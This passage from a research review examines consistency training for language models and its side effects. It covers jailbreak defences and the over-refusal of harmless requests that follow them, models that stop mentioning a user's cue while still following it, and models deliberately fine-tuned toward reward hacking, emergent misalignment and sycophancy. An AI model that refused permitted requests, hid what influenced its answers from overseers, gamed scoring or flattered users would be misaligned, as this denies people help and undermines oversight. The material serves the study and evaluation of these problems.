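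None of these studies compares a model before and after invariance training, so they don't show that such training caused the weakness. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) comes closer to showing how training can make a generative model ignore a negation. It looked at methods that change a single fact in a language model, such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models also confidently completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The proposed explanation is that the editing loss strengthens the link between the name and the new answer but does little to make the model use the words in between. BCT also rewards a fixed answer while some of the prompt varies, so it could have a similar effect if the varying part never matters in training, though nobody has tested this.

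### Equivariance as a remedy

A trainer who finds that a change matters can simply leave it out of the invariance loss. But this only removes the pressure to ignore the change. Equivariance goes further by requiring the model to respond to it:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

Several rows of the first table have an easily stated g′, the change that an edit g to the prompt should make to the answer. Removing an r from the word lowers the count by one. Changing "mate" to "sir" turns "du" into "Sie" and adjusts the verb. A grammatical error added to the witness's words also appears in the quotation, and a request for capital letters turns "Paris" into "PARIS".

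Pres and colleagues express such rules as a score for pairs of prompts and answers:

φ = 1[ R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂) ] − 1

If the prompts x₁ and x₂ are related by R, the answers y₁ and y₂ should be related by S. The term 1[…] is 0 if R holds but S doesn't, and 1 otherwise, so φ is −1 for an inconsistent pair and 0 for a consistent one. For negation, R could be "the two statements contradict each other" and S "the two verdicts contradict each other". To be consistent, a model that calls "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach" true must call "Ibuprofen can't irritate the stomach" false.

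The negation rule also excludes constant answers, which make an invariance loss zero. A model that always outputs "true" violates the rule on every contradictory pair. More generally, a constant answer k satisfies equivariance only if g′(k) = k, which is impossible when g′ always changes the answer. But a model that reversed every correct verdict would also satisfy the negation rule, so training still needs some correct answers.

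For other edits, nobody can write down g′. Replacing a word in a sentence might change its meaning completely or not at all. A weaker requirement is that the representation should contain enough information to identify the change. Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, tried this with images. They trained a network to ignore some distortions, such as cropping, and rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A small additional network had to predict the rotation from the representation. The total loss was

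L = L(invariance) + λ · L(predicting the change)

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, training the network to predict rotation raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on its representations from 92.0% to 94.1%. When Dangovski and colleagues instead trained the network to ignore rotation, accuracy fell to 86.3%. Making half the representation sensitive to rotation and the other half insensitive gave 91.3%, slightly below the 92.0% baseline. On the larger ImageNet, predicting rotation added only 0.5 to 1.3 points across three training methods.

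Sensitivity didn't always help. The network did better when it ignored mirroring and the removal of colour. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (2024) proves that in an extreme case, perfect sensitivity teaches a network nothing useful. For instance, a representation that recorded only the angle of rotation would predict that angle perfectly without describing the image. Training for sensitivity therefore needs something else to keep the representation informative about the image, as training for invariance does.

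Chuang, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *DiffCSE*, applied the idea to sentence embeddings. They built on SimCSE, which encodes each sentence twice while randomly switching off different parts of the network, and treats the two vectors as a matching pair in a contrastive loss. Earlier work had found that using sentences with replaced words as matching pairs made the embeddings much worse, so SimCSE leaves word replacement out. DiffCSE brings it back as a change that the vector must help to detect:

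1. The encoder turns the original sentence into a vector h.
2. A second, frozen model fills in randomly masked words of the sentence, often with different ones.
3. A third model, the discriminator, receives the edited sentence and h, and marks each word as original or replaced.
4. The discriminator's errors also adjust the encoder, which makes h more informative about the original wording.

After training, Chuang and colleagues discard the discriminator and keep the encoder. On seven tests, the average correlation between the vectors' similarity and human ratings rose from 76.25 to 78.49 (out of 100) when they started from BERT, and from 76.57 to 78.21 when they started from RoBERTa. Each result comes from a single training run.

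In further experiments, DiffCSE did best when trained with both of its losses. On the development set of one test, it scored 84.56 with both, 82.22 without the loss for detecting replaced words, and 54.48 without the contrastive loss. The best weight for the detection loss was only 0.005, mainly because that loss is much larger than the contrastive one.

DiffCSE handled some negations better than SimCSE. For "this is not a problem", SimCSE's closest match was "this is a big problem", whereas DiffCSE's was "i don't see why this could be a problem". But both wrongly matched "i think that is not a bad idea" with "i do not think it's a good idea". In a larger retrieval test, DiffCSE ranked the correct sentence first 78.87% of the time, compared with 77.84% for SimCSE. The test used 97 pairs of sentences, so the difference is probably two more successes in 194 searches.

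The DiffCSE vectors were also spread less evenly than those of SimCSE, and about as evenly as those of the original BERT. DiffCSE kept more of the relevant distinctions without spreading its vectors more evenly, which is another reason not to judge lost sensitivity by the geometry of the vectors alone.

Chuang and colleagues describe DiffCSE as equivariant, but the training never checks the equivariance equation. The encoder doesn't process the edited sentence, and no rule g′ specifies how its vector should differ. The result supports keeping embeddings sensitive to word replacement, but no stronger claim. In *D2CSE*, Lee (2023) combined the same two tasks while training only about 1% as many parameters, and reports better embeddings than earlier methods. This suggests that consistency training with small adapters could include a similar task, although a chat model would also have to use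 the retained information in its answers.

### The untested warning about attention to detail

When Irpan and colleagues introduced Activation Consistency Training (ACT), they warned that models trained to ignore irrelevant information might generalise wrongly by "ignoring too much information". They said that BCT and ACT might harm attention to detail more than their data suggest, and that their evaluations were not exhaustive. Their main reassurance is that the training had little effect on instruction-following, which they considered one of the abilities most likely to suffer.

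Their test of instruction-following is weak evidence that the model still follows detailed instructions. It used 191 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and recorded only whether the model refused. A model that answered every prompt but ignored requests for a formal tone, capital letters or three items would get a perfect score. Their other general test, MMLU, is multiple-choice, so it doesn't measure these abilities either.

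Irpan and colleagues updated only the attention blocks, so each token's input embedding still contains whatever information about spelling it had before. The risk is that later layers stop using that information.

The follow-up by Gautam and colleagues extends consistency training to four more safety problems, but its main results don't include tasks that depend on spelling, word order or style. A limited search found no study that tested models on such tasks before and after consistency training. The search didn't include separate queries for dialect, register or exact quotation, so a narrower test may exist.

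A researcher could run such a test with only a few hundred pairs like those in the first table, giving a point only when the model answers both prompts correctly. Scoring the prompts separately would be misleading, because a model that always answered "none" to the spelling question would get half of them right. The test should compare the original model, the consistency-trained model and a copy of the original given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. The pairs should also include kinds of edit that were not used in training, since Irpan and colleagues worry that a model might learn to ignore more than its trainers intended.

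## Lost sensitivity to roles, harmless requests and user cues

Researchers use consistency training mostly to make a model ignore text around a request, such as a fictional frame, facts about a character or the user's opinion. But that text can be part of what the user wants. A fictional frame can disguise a dangerous request, or the user may just want a story. Facts about a dictator can lead a model to adopt his views, but the model may also need them to play him in a history lesson. If a user asks about ibuprofen's risks and adds "I'm fairly sure it's harmless", the model should list the same risks as it would without the remark, though a helpful answer might also say that the user is mistaken.

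### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

To train models against jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful instructions in several kinds of misleading text. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt but complied with the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. Every target is therefore a refusal, which stops Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT) from teaching unsafe answers, but nothing in the pairs discourages a model from refusing every prompt.

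Irpan and colleagues then measured how often attacks succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. They also used XSTest and WildJailbreak to count how many harmless requests the model still answered when those requests resembled harmful ones. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, including those for Activation Consistency Training (ACT) and for ordinary fine-tuning on an older model's answers.

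| Training | Attacks succeeded, ClearHarm | Attacks succeeded, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

On average, attacks on the untrained model succeeded 57.5% of the time, and it answered 93.8% of the harmless requests. After BCT, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, but the model answered only 75.5% of the harmless requests, refusing about four times as many as before. ACT had a smaller effect on both, with averages of 38.1% and 88.3%.

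The sets of harmless requests are small, with 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. Even so, BCT's loss on WildJailbreak is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval was 95.2% to 100% before training and 64.4% to 81.7% after. On XSTest the two intervals overlap. The judge, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, adds some uncertainty. Irpan and colleagues checked 104 of its verdicts on harmless requests and agreed with 79%, though they had deliberately chosen difficult cases.

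The loss was smaller in four Gemma models. BCT lowered the share of harmless requests answered in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 7.7 points, and left it unchanged in the other. ACT lowered it in only one. In a post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues write that ACT had "virtually no negative impact on benign refusals". That description fits the Gemma results better than the Gemini results, where ACT lowered the XSTest score by 8 points and BCT lowered it by 12.

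A strong defence doesn't have to cause over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. On Gemma 2 27B, ACT cut attack success on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5%, and the model answered slightly more of the harmless requests than before. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches a model to recognise unsafe prompts with few false alarms, but that the model misses some attacks as a result.

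On Gemini, BCT's loss was about twice as large on WildJailbreak, whose harmless prompts imitate the style of attacks, as on XSTest. The model may have learned to treat this style as a reason to refuse, since every wrapped prompt in training led to a refusal. If so, training made it more sensitive to the wrapper and less sensitive to the request inside, the opposite of what was intended. A researcher could test this by giving the model each harmless request with and without the wrapper. If it refused only the wrapped version, it would be reacting to the wrapper, but if it refused both, it would have become more cautious in general.

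Irpan and colleagues don't count fine-tuning on the older model's answers as consistency training, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests answered. So at least part of the over-refusal probably comes from training on refusals, whatever their source.

The rule for choosing among training runs matters too. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the run with the highest harmonic mean on separate validation data:

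score = 2SH / (S + H)

Here S is the share of attacks that fail and H is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. For the test averages in the table, this formula gives 83.9 for BCT, 72.8 for ACT and 86.2 for the older model's answers. The formula treats S and H symmetrically, however rare attacks are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 suspicious-looking prompts are real attacks. At the measured rates, BCT would let about 6 attacks through and refuse about 2,430 harmless requests. ACT would let 38 through and refuse about 1,160. Which is better depends on how much harm a successful attack does. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the over-refusal to this rule and say that some other BCT runs gave up less helpfulness for a smaller gain in safety.

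Irpan and colleagues also say they didn't try to prevent over-refusal. Developers usually add training examples in which the model answers harmless requests that look harmful, and Irpan and colleagues expect a suitable mixture to solve the problem. This is plausible because such examples would provide the contrast that the refusal pairs lack. But they didn't test it, so it is unclear how much of BCT's protection would remain.

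Training a model to ignore something other than a jailbreak can also change what it refuses. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers, then tested it on ClearHarm. Its score rose from 0.49 to 0.87, but they describe this score in two opposite ways. In the main text, they call it the rate of successful attacks and conclude that the model had learned to keep cooperating with dangerous requests. In the appendix, they call it the refusal rate and present the rise as an improvement. The second meaning is more likely, because the appendix is more detailed and the introduction also refers to ClearHarm refusal. Even then, a higher refusal rate on harmful requests alone wouldn't show that the model had become better at telling them from harmless ones.

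### Roles that the model should refuse or accept

Jailbreaks often use role-play, and a model can decline the dangerous part while staying in the role. One prompt that Irpan and colleagues reproduce asked for dangerous instructions in the voice of a boastful expert. Gemini kept the voice but withheld the instructions after ACT, whereas after BCT it dropped the character and gave a standard refusal. This is a single pair of answers, though Irpan and colleagues say that ACT-trained models play along in this way more often.

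Gautam and colleagues tested roles more systematically, using 24 harmful personas, such as dictators and fictional villains, and 20 harmless ones, such as Marie Curie and Mozart. They placed biographical facts about a persona before a question. Each fact was innocuous alone, but together the facts could lead the model to take on the persona.

Two questions tested whether the model adopted the persona's identity, for example by asking its name. Two others tested its values by asking about ruling the world and about choosing between absolute power and a hundred strangers. The model answered each question three times. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the model had adopted the identity and scored the model's values from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer answers.

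Gautam and colleagues trained on 200 pairs and 200 ordinary instructions. In each pair, the wrapped prompt contained facts about Hitler, and the target came from the same question without those facts. The table shows the averages at the largest number of facts.

| Training | Harmful personas adopted | Score with harmful personas | Harmless personas adopted | Score with harmless personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
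| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

BCT removed harmful and harmless personas alike, without worsening the alignment score. Training on facts about Gandhi had the same effect as training on facts about Hitler. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model learned not to adopt any persona from biographical context. Whichever persona is used, the training target is the answer without a persona. To teach the model to tell harmless personas from harmful ones, a trainer would need pairs in which a harmless role changes the answer, and neither training run included any.

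Whether losing the harmless roles is a fault depends on the application. A general assistant that receives a biography of Marie Curie should perhaps keep its own name, while a museum's talking exhibit should introduce itself as Curie. The experiment gave the model facts without explicitly asking it to play anyone, so it doesn't show whether BCT would make a model ignore a direct request for role-play.

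Gautam, Shah and colleagues say in their post about the study that BCT preserves a model's ability to "engage constructively with biographical context" and that MLPCT, which matches feed-forward states, does not. The scores can't support either claim, because both value questions are about power and a model that ignored the biography could score 100 on them.

The test is also easier than it looks, because the BCT-trained model had practised giving its ordinary answers to the same questions during training. Gautam and colleagues drew the training questions from a pool of 19 that included all four test questions, so about 42 of the 200 training pairs would have used a test question. The model's perfect results therefore show that it generalises to new personas, but not how it would respond to new questions.

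MLPCT scored exactly 60 with all 20 harmless personas and exactly 100 with all 24 harmful ones. A model that ignored the personas would answer the same questions the same way each time, and under one rubric those answers should get about the same score. Either the model still reacted to the type of persona, or the judge applied different standards to the two groups. The appendix on this experiment gives the range of the score but not the judge's criteria, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

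The ACT results show a similar pattern. The ACT-trained model never adopted the personas of Darwin, Marie Antoinette, Pythagoras or Rosa Parks, which had the lowest scores of all the harmless personas, between 60 and 80. It also never adopted those of Hitler, Gaddafi or Saddam Hussein, which scored between 98 and 100. The judge may have seen the biography and given evasive answers lower scores only when the persona was harmless. BCT's perfect scores are consistent with this, because BCT trains the model to give full answers, which the judge might not have considered evasive. Scoring the same answers again with the biographies hidden would test this explanation. Until then, MLPCT's fall from 90 to 60 is weak evidence that MLPCT damaged the model.

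AttCT, which matches attention weights, left a clear difference between the scores for harmful and harmless personas. But it reduced adoption of both groups by nearly the same amount, so this difference may only mean that the suppression was incomplete. Suppose answers outside a role always score 100, as the untrained model's did when it received no facts. For harmful personas, an average of 11 with 93% adoption then implies a score of about 4 for answers within the role. If the model adopted every persona less often, without regard to its type, the expected score at 49% adoption would be

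0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 100 ≈ 53

The measured score for harmful personas was 49. The same calculation predicts 95 for harmless personas, and their measured score was 98. These estimates are rough because adoption and values come from different questions, but they give no sign that AttCT affected the harmful personas selectively. In Gautam and colleagues' figures, the gap between the two groups' scores narrows from 79 points to 49, although they say that AttCT widened it.

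The paper also describes its set-up inconsistently. The main text names the model as Gemma 3 27B, but the appendix describes Gemma 2 27B compressed to 4-bit weights. The captions of the detailed results also name Gemma 2, so that is probably the right version. The appendix gives each persona 16 facts but reports results for 32 facts drawn without repetition, which is impossible. Because each persona's adoption rate is based on only six answers, differences between individual personas could easily be due to chance.

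A smaller experiment suggests that consistency training can also make a model more responsive to roles. Gautam and colleagues had used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to stay calm under rejection. They gave this model facts about five harmful personas. When the facts came before the question, its average score was 62.5, compared with 52.6 for the untrained model. When the facts came after the question, it scored 48.0, compared with 77.8 for the untrained model. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to cooperate calmly with a persistent user, so it cooperated with what looked like an instruction to play a role. Models trained with ACT, MLPCT or AttCT on the same rejections scored close to the untrained model in both tests.

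### Models that stop mentioning a user's cue

A model's explanation of its answer should sometimes mention a cue even if the cue shouldn't have affected the answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to see what influenced the result. If a model writes that it chose B because the user seemed to prefer B, the developer can spot the problem. The problem is harder to find when the model follows the cue without mentioning it, because the reasoning looks sound.

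BCT discourages mentions of cues by design, because its target answers come from clean prompts, which contain no cue. Training on these answers makes others less likely, including those that mention the user's opinion and then correctly reject it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training causes obfuscation, in which a model stops mentioning a cue but still follows it.

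They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, a model that reasons before answering, to ignore a short argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They then tested this cue and five others on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The new cues included a user's stated preference, a fun fact about a wrong option, and an earlier turn in which the model had supposedly chosen a wrong answer.

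For each question, Imran and colleagues sampled one answer with the cue and one without. They counted a switch when the answer with the cue matched the suggested option and the answer without it did not. Among these switches, they measured how often the response contained text that would make no sense without the cue.

BCT substantially reduced this rate in both models, for the trained cue and for the average of the five new ones. In a control, Imran and colleagues applied the same training to two copies of the clean prompt. The models continued to mention cues about as often as before, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop. The most worrying result is that BCT made GPT OSS 20B mention the new cues less but didn't significantly reduce how often it switched towards them. It switched more often than before when the conversation contained a supposed earlier answer.

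The measure has a weakness, because a switch can also happen by chance. On very hard questions a model may be guessing. Two independent random guesses among five options would count as a switch towards the cue 16% of the time (4/5 × 1/5). The model has no influence to report in those cases. This can lower the rate of mentions even if the model remains equally open about real influence, as an invented example shows:

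| | Switches caused by the cue, all mentioned | Switches by chance, none mentioned | Share mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| After training | 10 | 10 | 50% |

This could explain part of the fall for the trained cue, where BCT greatly reduced switching. It poorly explains the result for GPT OSS 20B on the new cues, where mentions became rarer even though the average switch rate hardly changed. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that chance affects their switch rates. They also call their definition of a mention generous because it includes indirect references that a reader who didn't know the cue might miss.

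### Matching how often a behaviour occurs

Rate Matching Consistency Training (RMCT), the alternative that Imran and colleagues propose, compares only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The behaviour here is picking the option that the cue suggests. For each question, the model writes N answers to the clean prompt and N to the wrapped one. A classifier gives each answer a value T, which is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average of T is p(wrapped) for the wrapped prompt and p(clean) for the clean one. Each answer to the wrapped prompt then receives the reward

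r = −( p(wrapped) − p(clean) ) · ( T − p(wrapped) )

Suppose the model picks the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that picks this option receives a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer receives −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded answers more likely, so the rate with the cue falls from 40% towards 5%. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. If the rate with the cue is below the rate without it, the signs reverse.

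The reward has this form because RMCT aims to reduce half the squared gap between the rates, ½(p(wrapped) − p(clean))². With p(clean) held fixed, the gradient of this quantity is

( p(wrapped) − p(clean) ) · ∇p(wrapped), where ∇p(wrapped) = E[ (T − p(wrapped)) · ∇ log π(y) ]

Here π(y) is the probability the model assigns to answer y, and E is the average over its answers. Rewarding each answer with r therefore moves the weights in the direction that shrinks the gap. Estimating the rates from N samples adds an error of order 1/N, which is small for the N = 128 used by Imran and colleagues.

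Unlike BCT's loss, this reward doesn't depend on the wording of the answer. A response that discusses the user's opinion and then chooses another option gets the same reward as one that chooses that option without mentioning the opinion.

Like any pure consistency objective, the reward has trivial solutions. For example, a model that never chose any of the listed options would have a rate of zero on both prompts. To guard against this, Imran and colleagues penalize the model for moving away from a fixed reference model. They also describe an optional reward that ties the clean rate to its original value, but didn't use it in the experiments.

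RMCT reduced switching on the trained cue in both models, though less than BCT did. On the new cues, it matched BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and did better on GPT OSS 20B, where it significantly lowered average switching. It didn't significantly reduce mentions of any new cue in either model, and GPT OSS 20B mentioned the new cues more often on average than before training. But GPT OSS 20B mentioned the trained cue less often, so RMCT doesn't fully prevent the problem. When Imran and colleagues trained on two kinds of cue together, RMCT again reduced mentions, though much less than BCT did.

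Neither method measurably changed accuracy on the clean questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 13% before training, 16% after BCT and 18% after RMCT, while GPT OSS 20B scored 11%, 14% and 10%. These differences are within the margin of error, and a loss would be hard to detect when scores start this low.

RMCT needs fewer training questions than BCT but more computation. In preliminary runs, BCT needed at least 2,000 training examples to reduce switching significantly, while RMCT needed 64. But RMCT generated 128 answers to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 answers in total. In the main experiment, BCT trained on 4,096 examples, half of which were ordinary instructions.

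Rewarding only the final choice doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. Imran and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues in which training on outputs alone changed the reasoning before them. Training a model not to follow a cue can also discourage it from mentioning the cue if the two nearly always occur together in the sampled answers, because the reward then can't separate them.

Imran and colleagues leave jailbreaks and persona drift to future work. For roles, a trainer could define T as "the answer endorses harm" and let the model speak as Marie Curie or a villain as long as its answers endorsed harm at the same rate as under the clean prompt. The same difficulty would arise, however, if nearly every sampled answer in a villain's voice endorsed harm, because the reward would then push against the voice too.

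## Ambiguous requests and the narrowing of answers

Some requests have no single right answer, because the user could have meant more than one thing. The model has to guess, and the exact wording may be its best clue. A trainer could easily count these two prompts as equivalent:

- Name a few side effects of ibuprofen.
- Name a few risks of ibuprofen.

Either user might want the common effects, such as an upset stomach (reading A), or the dangerous ones, such as internal bleeding (reading B). The wording is often evidence of which one a user wants. Suppose that reading A is right for 70% of the people who write "side effects" and 40% of those who write "risks", and that both wordings are equally common.

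A calibrated model's probabilities match how often each reading is right. If it picks the likelier reading for each wording, it answers the first prompt with A, which is right 70% of the time, and the second with B, which is right 60% of the time, for an average of 65%. A model that must give both prompts the same answer does best by always choosing A, which is right 55% of the time.

Only the users who meant B, 45% of the total, are worse off. The calibrated model gives two-thirds of them the answer they wanted, and the model that always chooses A gives it to none. Among users who meant A, the share who get the right answer rises from 64% to 100%.

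### What an agreement penalty removes

Many invariance objectives compare the probabilities of answers rather than single answers. A formula that Hejabi and colleagues prove in an appendix shows where such a loss leads. They were analysing swarm distillation, an earlier method in which the model's output distributions on all the variants serve as targets for each one. Let p₁ = (0.7, 0.3) and p₂ = (0.4, 0.6) be the probabilities of A and B for the two wordings, and let m be their average. For any new distribution q,

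½ KL(p₁ ‖ q) + ½ KL(p₂ ‖ q) = KL(m ‖ q) + JS(p₁, p₂)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and JS the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Training can change only q, and KL(m ‖ q) is zero when q equals m. The loss therefore pulls both wordings towards the same split of 55/45.

The remaining term measures how much the two distributions disagreed to begin with. With H for entropy in bits, it is

JS(p₁, p₂) = H(m) − ½ [ H(p₁) + H(p₂) ] = 0.993 − 0.926 = 0.067 bits

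H(m) is the uncertainty about what the user meant before the wording is known, and the term after the minus sign is the average uncertainty once it is known. Their difference is the mutual information between the wording and the intended reading. In a calibrated model, the disagreement between the variants therefore equals the information the wording gives about intent. Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning (PPCL) penalises this divergence directly, and if a penalty reduces it to zero, the model's answers no longer use that information.

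A weaker penalty may do little harm. Suppose both distributions move towards 55/45 at the same rate. The model's preferred reading for "risks" changes only when the probability of A passes 50%, which happens two-thirds of the way to 55%. By then the divergence has fallen by 89%, to 0.007 bits, but a model that picks the more likely reading is still right 65% of the time. Its accuracy drops to 55% after that point. But the probabilities lose their calibration earlier, which matters if the model uses them to decide whether to ask the user.

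A task loss preserves the distinction between "side effects" and "risks" only if the reference answers reflect it. Trainers often paraphrase a request and give every paraphrase the same reference answer. If every request appears in both wordings, the wording carries no information about intent in the training data. Even ordinary fine-tuning on such data, with no invariance objective, would teach the model to ignore the difference.

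### From a shared split to a single answer

A model with a 55/45 split still gives reading B some of the time if it samples its answers. Training on the model's own answers can remove B altogether, depending on how the trainer chooses them. For the "side effects" prompt, where the model starts with a 70% probability of A, the targets would be as follows:

| Answer used as the target | Share of targets with reading A |
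|---|---|
| One random sample | 70% |
| One sample at temperature 0.7 | 77% |
| Majority of three samples | 78% |
| Majority of 15 samples | 95% |
| Most probable of three samples | 97% |
| Most probable answer overall | 100% |

A temperature below 1 makes likely answers even more likely. The table classifies answers only by which of the two readings they follow. Random samples leave the split unchanged on average, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the mix of targets. Every other rule shifts the model towards the reading that was already more likely, and repeating the training would shift it further.

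Flip-Flop Consistency, the method of Hejabi and colleagues, chooses its targets by a vote across wordings:

1. For each prompt variant, the model scores every possible label and votes for the most probable one.
2. A label that wins more than half of the votes becomes the target for all variants. If no label does, training skips the example.
3. A cross-entropy loss raises the probability of the winning label under every variant, including those that voted against it.
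4. A second loss selects the variants that backed the winner most confidently and pulls the other variants' distributions towards their average.

Some of the datasets have 15 variants per example, so eight votes make a majority. Suppose eight wordings resemble "side effects" and seven resemble "risks". Reading A wins eight to seven and becomes the target for all 15. A model that picked the likelier reading for each wording would be right 65% of the time, compared with 56% for one that always chose A.

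The rule about skipping examples gives some protection, because with only the two original prompts, the vote would be tied and training would skip them. But if every wording gave A a probability of 55%, the vote would be unanimous. The cross-entropy loss would then push A's probability towards 100%, removing B even though the variants already agreed.

Rewarding similar answers can have the same effect. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains models that answer questions with the help of retrieved documents. It rewards each sampled answer by its average similarity to answers sampled for other paraphrases of the question. If similarity were 1 for answers with the same reading and 0 for answers with different readings, the average reward for the two ibuprofen prompts would be 0.46 before training. It would rise to 0.505 if both prompts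 had the same 55/45 split between readings, and to 1 if every answer used the same reading, so the reward favours dropping one reading. The actual reward measures word overlap, which gives partial credit to an answer with the other reading.

The paper acknowledges that a model can answer an open-ended question accurately but inconsistently, or be "consistent yet unhelpful". It argues that consistency matters more in some settings, such as a bank whose customers use different words to ask how to close a savings account. Even there, the trainer has to know that the customers are asking the same thing.

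Trusting the majority makes sense when disagreement is a sign of error. Hejabi and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's consistent answers are more likely to be correct, while its wrong answers are scattered. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), which pools a model's answers across languages, reports supporting evidence from a multilingual knowledge test. Qwen2.5-14B's answer distributions had an average entropy of 0.41 when the model was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. Pooling them produced a theoretical accuracy of 77.0%, higher than the model achieved in any single language.

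Those questions have one correct answer, so a spread of answers means the model is unsure. When a request is ambiguous, a spread can be correct, because users mean different things by it. A majority vote treats both kinds of spread as noise. Hejabi and colleagues tested only classification tasks, on a 3-billion-parameter model, and found that agreement rose even on three datasets where the majority was unreliable. They say they didn't evaluate calibration or abstention (declining to choose).

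### Whether BCT makes answers less varied

Irpan and colleagues suggest that Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT) might encourage "lower-entropy responses" because it trains the model to reproduce specific tokens, and that Activation Consistency Training (ACT) may affect variety less because it matches activations instead. This is speculation based on reading Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals of jailbreaks, where the ACT-trained model gave more explanations and stayed in the role more often. Irpan and colleagues don't report the entropy of the answers.

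The proposed cause is also doubtful. As the table of targets shows, training on random samples doesn't narrow a distribution on average, although repeated training on a few examples might. A simpler explanation is that the clean prompts in the jailbreak experiment were blunt harmful requests, which a model would tend to refuse bluntly. BCT would then transfer this style to the wrapped prompts. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by comparing the variety of answers to wrapped prompts after training with the variety of answers to clean prompts before it.

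### How self-labelling changed models with induced faults

A model's answers can also be a mixture of good and bad behaviour, and training it on its own answers can change the proportions. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately fine-tuned to have a fault. These models came from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

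- In reward hacking, the model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing a program that works only for the known test cases.
- In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad answer, here risky financial advice, makes the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- In the spurious-correlation test, the model takes any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the review is positive.
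- In sycophancy, the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two were ACT and their own version of BCT. In the other five, the model labelled new prompts itself and trained on the labels:

- Self-Confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
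- Diverse-Decoding generates three answers with different procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-View Consistency asks for a direct answer, a step-by-step answer and a structured one. It keeps the direct answer only if at least one of the others agrees with it.
- Self-Refinement has the model revise a draft and keeps the revision.
- Self-Rewarding has the model grade its answer from 0 to 5 and puts the grade in front of it.

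The table shows how often the training reduced each fault and the average change in that fault's rate. The averages cover only models with up to 20 billion parameters.

| Induced fault | Runs in which it fell | Change, five self-labelling methods | Change, ACT | Change, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 points | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 points | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
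| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 points | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 points | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Training mostly reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking but usually increased sycophancy. Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani treat the share of runs as their main measure. They report 602 runs in total, but the groups behind these shares add up to 682, apparently because they counted only half of the ACT and BCT runs in the total.

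The sycophancy result seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with both ACT and BCT. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the answers to clean prompts often showed the same fault. This explanation is incomplete, because the clean prompt they show only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

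ACT and BCT may also have damaged the models. On MMLU, where guessing scores 0.25, the models averaged 0.28 after ACT and 0.26 after BCT. The appendix gives about 0.52 for the other five methods. A badly damaged model might stop reward hacking because it can no longer do the task. But the scores are uncertain, since the appendix also groups 482 self-labelling runs by model, and those averages imply an overall score of about 0.33 instead of 0.52.

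The effects also depended on the model. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, self-labelling raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version and lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani call the results at this size exploratory because they used only one random seed.

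### Selection or distribution shift

One possible explanation is that the methods select faulty answers more or less often than chance would. Suppose a method samples k answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is faulty. Africa and Mani prove that increasing k can't lower the rate of faulty answers if η never falls as the score rises, and can't raise it if η never rises with the score.

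The proof relies on the fact that the highest of k independent scores tends to exceed a single score:

P(highest score ≤ t) = P(single score ≤ t)ᵏ

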